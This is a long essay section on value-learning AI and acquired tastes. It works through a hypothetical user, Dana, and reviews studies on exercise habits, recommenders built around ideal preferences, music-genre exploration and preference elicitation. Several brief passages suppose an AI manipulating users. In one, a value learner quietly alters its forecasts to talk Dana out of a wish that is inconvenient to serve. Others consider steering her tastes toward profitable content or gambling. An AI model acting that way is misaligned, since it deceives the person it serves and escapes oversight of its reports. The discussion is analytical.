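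Both studies concern how a workout feels now, so they can't show that anyone acquired a taste. But they are a reason to check whether Dana's 2 for running reflects whole runs or mostly the first ten minutes. If it reflects mostly the first ten minutes, some of the distance between her and R is a mistake that the value learner could correct this week.

In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Charness and Gneezy paid students $25 to visit a gym once in a week and offered some of them a further $100 for eight more visits over the next four weeks. In the weeks after the payments stopped, those offered the extra money went about twice as often as they had before the study. The whole gain came from people who had not been regular gym-goers. A second study also found improvements in weight, waist size and pulse rate, so people were not simply replacing exercise they had been getting elsewhere, but neither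 result shows that they enjoyed the exercise.

Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, used similar payments and also measured what people expected. They offered participants coupons that paid a set amount for each gym visit in a particular later week. Someone who expects to go three times should value such a coupon at about three times the payment, so the price people put on it shows how often they expect to go. Participants greatly overestimated how often they would go. The month of paid visits left a small habit of about a quarter of an extra visit per week. Participants had not foreseen this habit, and most of it disappeared over the winter break.

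People seem to underestimate how much they will enjoy each workout and overestimate how many they will do. They also overlook how practice will affect their later behaviour. A value learner that adjusted all of Dana's exercise forecasts upwards, or all of them downwards, would make some of them less accurate.

Newer and much larger studies suggest that lasting habits are hard to create. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits by 9% to 27% while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best, so experts' forecasts also need testing.

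It seems plausible that enjoyment helps a habit last. Freethink's *No pain, no gain?* describes a survey of more than 200 people at nine health clubs, in which those who enjoyed exercise more had stronger habits and exercised more often. But the survey covered only a single point in time. Enjoyment may have kept people exercising, regular exercise may have become more enjoyable, or people who hated it may already have left the clubs.

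### Keeping the aim and replacing the forecast

Because Dana's aim is separate from her forecast, a value learner can accept her aim and get the forecast from a better source. Under the selection rule, it would describe to Dana the selves it predicts before asking her to choose among them.

Suppose it finds that three months of hard running would leave Dana with a rating of 4, although she expects 8. R would then look like this:

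| R | Television | Running | Classical music |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Dana imagines her | 4 | **8** | 3 |
| As she would turn out | **4** | **4** | 3 |

Dana ranked R first because she thought R loved running. The real R likes running only about as much as television, which she now enjoys less than Dana does. In the simple model of Dana's year, running would give her 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 points instead of the 27 she expected, and television would have given her 24. Going back to television after the first quarter wouldn't help unless her old pleasure in it returned, because R rates television 4 too.

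Her behaviour could hide the failure. With $\beta$ at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the chance that this R goes running on any evening as

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^4 + e^3} \approx 0.42$$

which is almost exactly three evenings a week. That is how often Dana may have wanted to run, so a system that counted runs would report success. But she would be running because television had become less appealing, and the average rating of her evenings would have fallen from about 5.8 to 3.8. The system can avoid this mistake only by asking how much she enjoys the runs.

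The corrected forecast shows that three months of hard running is a bad way for her to come to enjoy running. She still wants to enjoy it, so the value learner should look for a better plan. If six months of short, easy runs with friends would bring her rating of running to 7 and leave television at 6, it should offer her that plan and explain how it differs from the one she had in mind. If no plan is likely to work, it should tell her so. She might then choose to become M, or keep her taste for television and go on wishing she enjoyed running.

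Usually the system will be unsure. Suppose it thinks that R would rate running 8 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise. If we add up the ratings of different selves, with the assumption about comparing them that this involves, then a year of running has a higher expected total than a year of television when

$$27p + 15(1 - p) > 24$$

so $p$ has to be above 0.75. Over two years the totals are 59 if it works, 31 if it doesn't and 48 for television, and $p$ only has to be above about 0.61. Dana may also care about the taste for more than the points it brings, and could reasonably accept worse odds. But she should know what the odds are, and her own confidence is a poor way to estimate them.

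Other people's experiences may be a better source. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues had students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who knew only how much another student had enjoyed it predicted more accurately than those who had information about the date. People expected the opposite, so Dana may be reluctant to trust a forecast based on someone else's experience, even when it is more accurate than her own.

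Strangers' ratings are less useful when tastes vary widely, as they do for durian and as people's reactions to eating yogurt repeatedly did. The value learner would then need ratings from people who resemble Dana, including some who tried running and gave up, since ratings from those who still run will be too favorable. Dana's own early runs would add evidence that no stranger can supply. She could rate each run at the beginning, in the middle and an hour afterwards to show whether the whole run was improving or only the part she used to dread.

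The system should also write down its forecasts and compare them with those ratings. If it could change its forecasts without anyone seeing, it might talk Dana out of a wish that was inconvenient to serve by predicting that she would never acquire the taste. If it predicts a 4 and she is already reporting a 6 after five weeks, it should raise its forecast and let her carry on.

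## Experiments with recommenders that follow what people wish to like

Recommender systems are the closest thing to a value learner that most people already use. They usually follow people's current tastes, but a few researchers have built recommenders that follow what people would ideally read or what music they want to explore. These experiments involve articles and songs, so they are more relevant to Dana's interest in classical music than to her wish to enjoy running.

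### Ideal preferences for articles

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually want to read with those based on what they would ideally want to read. In a training study, 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, they rated out of 100 how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

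The researchers used these answers to train models that predict people's actual and ideal preferences from their read-now and save-for-later ratings. The 6,488 people in the main experiment therefore didn't have to state their ideal preferences. They gave the two ratings for 42 posts, and the models estimated which of 10 other articles best matched each person's actual preferences and which best matched their ideal ones. Each participant then received the top article from one of these estimates or a random article.

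The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the actual recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. For some people, both would have suggested the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. The ratings below are on a 7-point scale.

| Outcome | Recommender for actual preferences | Recommender for ideal preferences |
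|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

If the two groups were about the same size, the test statistics imply that the ideal recommender, compared with the other recommender, raised the feeling of being better off by about 0.37 standard deviations, time well spent by 0.20 and willingness to pay by 0.10, but lowered enjoyment by about 0.26. Both recommenders beat the random article on every measure.

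The figures for choosing an article are lower than they may look, because the alternative was a random article from the same ten. Most people who were offered their predicted ideal article chose the random one instead. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were already keen on it.

This is good evidence that people can value a recommendation more while enjoying it less. Dana might react the same way to a single run, rating the hour a 2 but still being glad she had gone. But she wishes to come to enjoy running, and reading one article is too little practice to show whether a taste will grow.

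It is also unclear how many participants had a wish about their tastes. Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to hold, which makes it a second-order preference. But someone could say they would ideally read about pensions because the information is useful, without wishing to find pensions fascinating. They could also be thinking of what a sensible adult ought to read.

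One result from the training study gives some support to this last possibility. Choosing articles for each person, instead of giving everyone the article with the highest average rating, raised actual preference scores by 6.6 points but ideal scores by only 3.2. People's ideals may be more alike than their actual wants, as we would expect if many were reporting a shared view of respectable reading. Ideals might also be alike because useful articles are useful to nearly everyone, or the gain might have been smaller because the models were worse at predicting ideals.

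The comparison was also slightly lopsided, because the actual recommender was not much better than the ideal one at choosing what people actually preferred. In simulated recommendations for people in the training study, the ideal recommender's choices scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference than the actual recommender's, and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. A platform with far more data might face a steeper trade-off between ideal and actual preference. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects.

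The experiment came closest to detecting a new taste when it asked people how likely they were to read similar articles in future. The actual recommender did not score higher on this question, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Among people who had not chosen the article they were given, those who read an ideal recommendation gave answers 0.27 points higher than those who read an actual one. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it is based on what people said just after reading, so it is more a reason to run a longer study than evidence that anyone's tastes had changed.

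### Choosing a genre to explore

Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen design recommenders for people who want to develop a new taste. In their first design, described in *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* (2019), users picked a new genre and compared three ways of introducing it. One method recommended the genre's most typical tracks, another recommended the genre's tracks that best matched the user's current preferences, and a third mixed the two. The mixture's recommendations were more accurate and more typical of the genre than the personalized ones. People who were more actively engaged with music found the mixture more helpful. The study did not track whether users came to like the genre.

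In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) extended the design to four sessions over six weeks. They recruited active Spotify users, showed them 13 genres with the least familiar at the top, and told them to pick one they were curious about and would like to know better. Classical music was the most popular choice. After each session, participants had a playlist to listen to before the next.

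The system gave every track in the genre a score for how well it matched the listener's own top tracks and another for how well it matched typical tracks of the genre. Both scores used four features of the sound: energy, positivity, danceability and how acoustic it was. A slider set the weight $w$ on the personal match:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{score}_{\text{personal}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{typical}}$$

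Suppose Dana explores classical music, and a quiet piano piece scores 0.9 for matching her tastes and 0.3 for being typical, while a symphony scores 0.3 and 0.9. With $w$ at 0.8, the piano piece has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.42. With $w$ at 0.2, the totals are reversed and she gets the symphony. Liang and Willemsen randomly assigned people to start with a playlist made at one of these two settings, and let them move the slider from the second session on.

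The starting playlist affected where people put the slider in the second session, but this effect soon faded. The average setting ended up around 0.6. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. By then, the average of their top tracks on Spotify had moved 0.034 closer to the genre they had chosen, on a measure where starting distances lay between 0 and about 1. The move was larger for those who started with the more typical playlist.

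That shift is small and may not reflect a change in taste. The researchers had asked participants to play the playlists, and playing a track can make it a top track whether or not the person likes it. The profiles of people who used Spotify every day shifted less than those of people who used it two to five times a week. Liang and Willemsen point out that daily users listen to much more other music, which would dilute the playlist's effect. This is plausible, but it also suggests that the measure partly depends on how much of a person's listening the researchers had assigned.

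The study had no control group, so we can't tell how far people's top tracks would have moved without the tool. We might expect some movement towards the chosen genre by chance, because many people chose a genre unusually far from what they happened to be playing that month.

The ratings do not clearly show a growing taste either. People found later playlists more helpful and better suited to them, but no more satisfying. The share who replayed a playlist fell from 86% for the first to 55% for the third. Participants may have lost interest in the genre, or just in the study. Everyone had to pick a genre to take part, so someone who chose jazz may only have been curious about it, which is a weaker wish than wanting to come to love it.

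### Small steps towards a new genre

A slider changes the mix of tracks but keeps the listener inside the new genre from the start. Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), at Delft University of Technology and the music video company XITE, tried to lead listeners there gradually in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*. Participants chose 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre to explore. The system mapped songs by sound, genre, expert groupings and who liked them, and linked each song to its 10 nearest neighbours. It then found paths through these links from the listener's favourites to central examples of the genre.

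Since nobody knew beforehand which paths a listener would enjoy, one version learned from likes and dislikes. It represented its belief about each path with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible chances that the listener will like the path's songs. Every path began at $\text{Beta}(1, 1)$, which treats all chances as equally probable and has an average of 0.5. After feedback on a song, the system updated every path according to how similar its own song at that step was:

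$$\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}\big(\alpha + r w,\; \beta + (1 - r) w\big)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, and $w$ is the similarity. If Dana likes a song on one path, that path's distribution becomes $\text{Beta}(2, 1)$, with an average of 0.67. The distribution for a path whose song has a similarity of 0.6 becomes $\text{Beta}(1.6, 1)$, with an average of about 0.62. To choose the next songs, the system drew a random value from each path's distribution and used the 20 paths with the highest values. This favoured paths that had gone well while occasionally selecting uncertain ones.

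Participants went through six steps of 20 songs each within two weeks. One group received songs from the new genre throughout. The other two moved toward it gradually, one on paths that ignored feedback and the other on paths that adapted to it. At the end, people on the gradual paths rated their affinity for the genre 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who went straight to it. They also liked 34% of the songs they received from the genre, compared with 12% for the direct group. The adaptive paths did somewhat better than those that ignored feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

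These differences are large, but only 21 of the 30 people who started the study finished it, and only six of those were in the group that went straight to the new genre. If people who disliked the genre were more likely to leave one group than another, the final scores would be misleading. Some participants also worked for the music video platform. The study had no group that received ordinary recommendations, as Nonnemaker and colleagues acknowledge.

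The result is compatible with the Spotify study, even though people exploring a distant genre in that study were more satisfied with the typical playlist than with the personalized one. Liang and Willemsen's personalized playlist consisted entirely of tracks from the new genre, while the Delft paths began with songs close to those listeners already enjoyed. Dana might do best with a path that starts from film scores she likes and reaches a complete symphony some weeks later. A shorter path of only the least demanding classical pieces might leave her knowing little about what M hears.

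The same method could lead Dana towards almost any genre, including one that earned the platform more money. Nonnemaker and colleagues raise this risk and think users should choose the genre. Their study tests a way to lead people towards a taste they have asked for, without testing whether it was the right taste to ask for.

### Exposure to a taste nobody asked for

People may come to like music without first wishing to. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) studied the effect of exposure on people who had not asked to acquire the taste. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. During the middle four weeks of the 12-week study, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday. One group heard a different style of electronic music each day, and the other heard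 only trance.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, and counting the yeses. Among the 94 people they analysed, openness rose slightly over the four weeks of exposure, but four weeks later it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. The median was 4 out of 5 throughout, which left little room for an increase. It also suggests that many participants were open to the music before they heard any of it.

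The variety of the mixes made no significant difference to openness, but it did affect curiosity. The group that heard many styles opened the optional playlists of full tracks more often than the trance group, even after mixes that many of them had disliked. The trance group tended to like its mixes more, although this difference was weak. A system would therefore have picked trance if it were optimized for immediate liking, but the varied mixes if it were optimized for continued exploration.

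At the end of the study, Porcaro and colleagues also asked people to rate how open they had been before it and how open they were now. On a separate 5-point scale, the averages were 2.94 for before and 3.48 for now. These ratings suggest a lasting change, whereas the repeated measurements show at most a faint one. Both results could be right because the questions were different, but people may also remember more change than took place. A value learner should therefore compare Dana's current ratings with ones it recorded earlier rather than ask her how much her tastes have changed.

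Comparing this study with the Spotify one can't show whether tastes last longer when people choose them, because the two measured different things at different times. Liang and Willemsen took their final measurement while people were still using the playlists, whereas Porcaro and colleagues took theirs a month after the mixes had stopped. To isolate the effect of wanting to acquire a taste, researchers would have to give the same music for the same time to people who had asked for it and people who hadn't.

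### Tastes that take years to form

Even 12 weeks may be too short to learn to enjoy an unfamiliar style. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarizes a mathematical model, published in 2026, of what happens when a recommender evaluates content too early. In the model, a listener's enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity, then falls as the style becomes stale. Low engagement with a new style may mean that it is bad or that the listener has not heard enough of it yet.

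Knight describes two ways for a recommender to go wrong. It may correctly model how familiarity affects enjoyment but plan only a few weeks or months ahead, so that it stops recommending a new style before enjoyment develops. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and fail to account for the effect of its own past recommendations. It then keeps recommending familiar styles, and the data it collects seem to support that choice. Its predictions can become very accurate while it serves listeners badly, because listeners never hear enough of other styles to prove the predictions wrong.

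The simple model of Dana's year illustrates the short-sighted version, because running overtakes television only in the third quarter. A platform that ran a three- or six-month test would measure correctly and still conclude that Dana should watch television.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that a moderately inaccurate recommender can serve people better over time than a precise one. Its mistakes expose listeners to unfamiliar styles and give them a rest from favourites they have heard too often. Too much randomness makes things worse, because the recommender loses useful information about what people like.

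Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight tested the model with 1,000 simulated runs and no human participants. The simulations show what follows from the model's assumptions, but not how quickly real tastes form or how often real platforms make these mistakes. Knight's main example is that an engagement-driven algorithm in the late 1970s might have stopped promoting hip-hop before listeners learned to appreciate it. The example makes the mechanism easy to understand, but nobody can check whether this would have happened.

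*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which improvements to the recommender increased engagement and shifted viewing from a few hugely popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. This is some evidence that more accurate recommendations don't always narrow what people watch. It doesn't refute Knight's model of how each person's tastes develop over years, because viewers as a group could spread out across more titles while each of them kept to a familiar style.

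If Knight's mechanism is real, a recommender could use Dana's wish to choose which new taste to encourage, and as a reason to continue through the months when her ratings are low. Random errors would be as likely to introduce her to a taste she would hate to acquire as to running or classical music.

### Asking for a taste in words

Neither a click nor a slider can fully express such a wish. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people request kinds of content directly, so that someone could ask for more about saving for retirement and less celebrity gossip even if their clicks suggested the opposite. With a control that accepted ordinary sentences, people could also state the aim behind a request. Dana could type "more classical music" to ask for content, or "help me learn to like classical music, starting with pieces close to film scores, and stop if I still dislike it in June" to ask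 for a taste and specify a route and a deadline.

A feed full of symphonies would match both of Dana's sentences, so checking the feed against her words is not enough to evaluate this kind of control. To find out whether the feed had fulfilled the second sentence, researchers would need to track her enjoyment until June and for some time after the system stopped helping. They would also need to know how the system resolved conflicts between her sentence and her behaviour. A recommender that still gave most weight to engagement might drop the request after she skipped the first few symphonies, although early dislike is what she asked for help with. One that ignored her behaviour completely might keep playing symphonies long after the attempt had clearly failed.

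### A trial of the wish against the other self

Khambatta and colleagues compared recommendations based on a person's actual preferences with recommendations based on the same person's ideal preferences, and the music studies either let people choose a genre or chose one for everybody. These studies did not test the selection rule's claim that when a person could become either R or M, it is better to help them become the one they now wish to be. To test that, researchers would have to help some people acquire the taste they ranked second.

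Researchers could recruit people who would like to acquire a taste for both running and classical music but want one more than the other. Before the trial, each person would rank the two tastes, say how strong the preference was and predict how much they would enjoy each activity after practice. Recording the wish before the trial matters because the help people receive could influence it. The researchers would then randomly assign people to begin with their first-ranked taste, begin with their second, or carry on with their usual evenings.

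Everyone in the first two groups would get six months of equally good help, then three months without it. They would rate their enjoyment during and after each session, including the unpleasant early ones, and the researchers would record how they spent their free evenings after the help stopped. The months without help are important because many of the exercise habits discussed earlier disappeared when a programme ended.

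Comparing the groups at this point would show whether people got more enjoyment from the taste they had wished for. But if everyone were like Dana in the simple model, the groups would not differ, since running and music give her the same total enjoyment. Asking people whether they were glad to have the new taste would not reveal a difference either, because R and M would each approve of her own taste.

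So the groups would then swap, with the runners taking up music and the listeners taking up running. After another six months, everyone would have practised both, in an order chosen at random, and would say which taste they would keep if they could keep only one. The possible results for people who, like Dana, had wished to enjoy running are as follows.

| Those who began with running would keep | Those who began with music would keep | What this would suggest |
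|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | The wish matches a preference that survives both orders |
| Running | Music | People keep whichever taste they acquired first |
| Music | Running | People keep whichever taste they acquired last |
| Music | Music | The wish picked the taste that they value less after trying both |

The result in the first row would support following the wish only if people who had wished to enjoy music tended to keep music. If they too kept running, the trial might only have shown that running is easier to love. The results in the second and third rows would count against the idea that there is a single informed preference to discover, though a value learner might still use the wish to break the tie.

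People may also work harder at a taste they asked for, or resent being given the other one. Extra effort would be a good reason for a value learner to follow the wish, since a taste is more likely to develop if a person works at it. But the wish would then have predicted effort rather than identified the self who is better off. The researchers could record how much people practised and compare those who practised about equally, although this comparison would be less reliable because practice would not be random.

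The same trial could test other selection rules. Because people begin with running or music at random, about half of them will begin with the taste that any given rule would have picked. Researchers could, for example, compare following the wish with following a forecast based on similar people's ratings. Only people for whom these two rules pick different tastes would help to compare the rules. In Khambatta and colleagues' training study, the actual and ideal recommenders would have disagreed for about half of the participants.

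To see how large such a trial would need to be, suppose that enjoyment ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{0.5^2} \approx 251$$

Comparing starting with the favourite taste and starting with the other would therefore take about 500 people. If the wish and the forecast disagree for only half of the participants, about 1,000 would have to finish to compare following the wish with following the forecast. If half drop out, 2,000 would have to start, not counting the group that carries on as usual. This is fewer people than Khambatta and colleagues recruited, but each would have to take part for well over a year instead of reading one article. People who wish for neither taste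 could not take part, because they would have no ranking to test.

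## When a person has no wish about which tastes to acquire

People could acquire far more tastes than they could ever think about, so everyone lacks wishes about most of them. Suppose Dana had never wished she enjoyed running. R and M would still disagree about her free hour, but the value learner couldn't use the selection rule, because Dana wouldn't have ranked the selves she could become.

### Four ways to lack a wish

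| Dana's situation | What she might say if someone asked | What the value learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| She has never heard of the activity | "What's that?" | Nothing about what she wants |
| She knows the activity but has never considered wanting to enjoy it | "I've never thought about it." | Nothing yet, although she could form a view |
| She has considered it and doesn't care either way | "I wouldn't mind, but I wouldn't miss it." | She has no favourite among the selves |
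| She wishes to keep her tastes as they are | "I like being someone who loves television." | It should leave her tastes alone |

Dana may never have heard of change ringing, in which a team rings church bells in constantly changing orders. She has known about running all her life, but may never have considered that she could come to like it.

Only the wish to keep her tastes is a second-order preference that can guide the value learner. With that wish, she ranks her present self above R and M, so under the selection rule the system should follow her present tastes. If she is indifferent, she ranks the selves equally, and the system can't use the rule to choose between them. Even if she doesn't care whether she loves running, she might still mind spending three months of evenings on something she rates 3.

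In all four cases, Dana watches television and never mentions her tastes. A designer who took her silence for contentment would be right if she wanted to keep her tastes, but wrong if she would be delighted to learn that some people who hate running come to love it. Circumstances can also stop a wish from forming. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care. Similarly, a woman whose school treated sport as something for boys may never have thought of wanting to enjoy it.

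Treating silence as consent would be worse. If Dana has said nothing, she hasn't objected to becoming R, M or the online gambler, so the system could turn her into whichever self was easiest to please. Her approval afterwards would not make this acceptable. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Turning Dana into the gambler might well pass this test. Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have manipulated people into approving of it, and suggests that they should agree both before and after. But if Dana has never considered the matter, she has no opinion beforehand, and if the system counted her silence as a yes, Pettigrew's test would add nothing to Paul and Sunstein's.

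### What the system could do without asking

The simplest fallback is to keep serving Dana's present tastes. She gets an evening she rates 6, and nobody interferes with her. But she may never find out what else she could enjoy, and watching more television maintains her taste for it.

#### Following the tastes she would have developed anyway

People's tastes change without a value learner's help, and the system could follow those changes. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *natural shifts reward*. In their dynamic-reward model, it scores each step by the tastes the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

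$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; r_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ is the chance that the person would have tastes $\theta$ at step $t$ under that policy.

In the simple model of Dana's year, she starts as B. If she would watch television all year without the system, she would stay B, and the objective would recommend television. But suppose a colleague is starting a running club, and there is a chance $q$ that Dana would join on her own and have R's tastes from the second quarter on. In each later quarter, running would score $8q + 3(1-q)$ and television $4q + 6(1-q)$. Running scores higher if $q$ is above $3/7$, or about 43%.

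The system can't raise its score by giving Dana tastes that are easier to satisfy, because its influence doesn't change the weights. But it can still harm someone like Derek. If his assistant left him alone, he would keep his ambition to be a poet without pursuing it. The objective would therefore score his life by that ambition, and the assistant would push him into a career he would hate.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that this objective doesn't help people develop better tastes than they would have developed anyway. Those tastes have no special authority. If Dana would have drifted towards whatever a streaming company advertised most heavily, the system would follow the advertising. It is also hard to know which tastes Dana would have developed without the system, especially once it has been part of Dana's life for years.

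#### Acting only where every self agrees

A more cautious objective, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, lets the system act only if no self would be worse off than under inaction. With $V_\theta(\pi)$ as the total that self $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$, a policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

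The system then chooses a Pareto-efficient policy $\pi$ from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy $\pi'$ has $V_\theta(\pi') \ge V_\theta(\pi)$ for every self and $V_\theta(\pi') > V_\theta(\pi)$ for at least one.

If the system does nothing, Dana watches television, so every self compares the alternatives with that.

| Self | Television (inaction) | Running | Classical music |
|---|---|---|---|
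| Dana now | **6** | 2 | 3 |
| B | **6** | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | **8** | 3 |
| M | 4 | 2 | **8** |

Dana and B both rate television above running and music, so they would veto both. M would also veto running, and R would veto music. Every hour away from television lowers B's total by 3, so mixing the activities doesn't help, and inaction is the only option left.

The rule has the advantage of not requiring a point from R to be worth the same as a point from B. But it can't weigh R's large gain against B's smaller loss, so B can block everything. With these ratings, it would forbid even a single trial run, since the ratings measure only how much each self enjoys the hour, not what Dana might learn from it.

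ParetoUD does permit action when doing nothing is bad enough. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. If Dana would otherwise spend her hour reloading her email, which every self rated 1, the rule would allow television, running or music. It would not choose between them, because none is better than another for every self.

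Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers may need to reconsider whether to build it. This is sensible for a system that could drastically change someone's life, but it seems too strict for one that recommends a concert.

#### Offering samples

The system could instead offer Dana a brief trial that she can easily quit. One run would give her 4 points less than an evening of television, and one evening of music 3 points less, so by trying both she would lose little more than an evening of television is worth to her. If she had never heard of change ringing, an hour in a bell tower would also introduce her to it, so that she could form a wish about whether to acquire the taste.

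However, short samples favour tastes that people acquire quickly. After a brief trial of everything, Dana would be B, who still prefers television, and a system that relied on her ratings would conclude that she had no reason to change. It would learn more by asking whether she would like to enjoy each activity more than she did. The system also has to consider how easily people can stop. An evening on the slot machines might cost no more than a concert, but some people would find it much harder to stop after one evening.

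### Asking without supplying the answer

Asking Dana could show which kind of absence the system faces, but only if she knows enough to answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes someone shopping for hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Asking this person about lug depth is useless without an explanation. With other features, people know what they like only once they see examples.

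Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. Nobody could answer every question directly. After asking for examples, people stated a preference 85% of the time, and after asking for an explanation, 75% of the time. Different people needed help with different features. A value learner should therefore explain change ringing, and perhaps play a recording, before it asks Dana whether she would like to enjoy it.

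AI systems can be good at finding items that match known preferences and still be bad at this kind of conversation. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended items with 94.3% accuracy when it received a shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had five turns to help simulated shoppers who had not yet formed most of their preferences, the shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time.

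The simulated shoppers each had a target item, so the right conversation could uncover what they wanted. Dana may have no existing wish to uncover. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. If that is right, a wish that Dana forms during the conversation isn't suspect just because it is new. She might value being outdoors and seeing her friends, and sensibly conclude that she would like to enjoy running. But the wish is a poor guide if it comes from the wording of the question.

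#### How a question can create a preference

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) show how much the wording can matter. They told 146 students that their professor would be giving a poetry reading. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. Then they told everyone that the reading was free. Of those first asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those first asked about being paid.

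The students might have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues ran another experiment in which students first heard the professor read for a minute. The last digit of each student's social security number decided which question they answered, and both questions were on the same page, so students could see that the assignment was arbitrary. The gap grew to 49% against 9%. This implies the opening question determined the answer for at least 40% of the students, even after they had heard the sample.

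Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad, but a poetry reading is ambiguous. Wanting to enjoy running may be just as ambiguous to someone who has never considered it. If the system asks Dana whether she would pay for a coach who could teach her to love running, she may think of that love as a benefit. If it asks how much someone would have to pay her to run for three months, she may think of running as an ordeal.

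Her later answers might not reveal the problem. In a further experiment, students who were first asked about paying offered more money for longer readings, while those who were first asked about being paid demanded more money for them. Each group's answers were consistent, but the groups disagreed about whether the reading was worth having. Dana could likewise give a series of consistent answers that all depended on an arbitrary first one.

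Questions appear to have a weaker effect on behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of whether asking people about their intentions changed what they did, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an effect of only 0.06 across 43 randomized studies with more than 104,000 people. In the six studies with plans registered in advance, the effect was −0.02, which is effectively zero.

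The average for physical activity was higher, at 0.21. *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior* reports a similar effect among overweight and obese people, who said they were slightly more active three months after filling in a questionnaire about exercise. These were self-reports, so the questionnaire may have changed their answers more than their activity.

A question alone is therefore unlikely to get Dana off the sofa for long. But a careless answer matters more when a value learner asks the question, because the system acts on what she says. She might say yes to a flattering question and forget about it by morning, while the system plans three months of runs.

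The system could reduce this risk by asking Dana whether she would like any of her tastes to change, or would rather keep them as they are, before it mentions running. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people mark their answers as tentative or "not sure", treating those answers differently, and giving people a chance to revise them before the system does anything high-stakes. A tentative yes from Dana might justify one easy run with a friend, after which the system could ask again in different words.

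### Is anything missing?

Suppose the system asks carefully and Dana still has no wish. Many philosophers would say this leaves nothing to correct, because people can differ in their tastes without anyone being wrong. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, sets out their case before arguing for a different view. Mark Schroeder imagines Ronnie, who loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, and Bradley, who hates dancing and so has a reason to stay away. It would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. Thomas Nagel says that many of the things we pursue have value for us only because we have taken an interest in them.

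If Ronnie and Bradley can differ without error, so can R and M. Neither is the right self for Dana to become, and since she has taken no interest in running, she isn't overlooking a reason to run. This is a strong argument against correcting her tastes, but it doesn't show that the system may pick a self at random. Changing someone's tastes without being asked needs a justification even if the new tastes are no worse.

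#### Choosing by enjoyment

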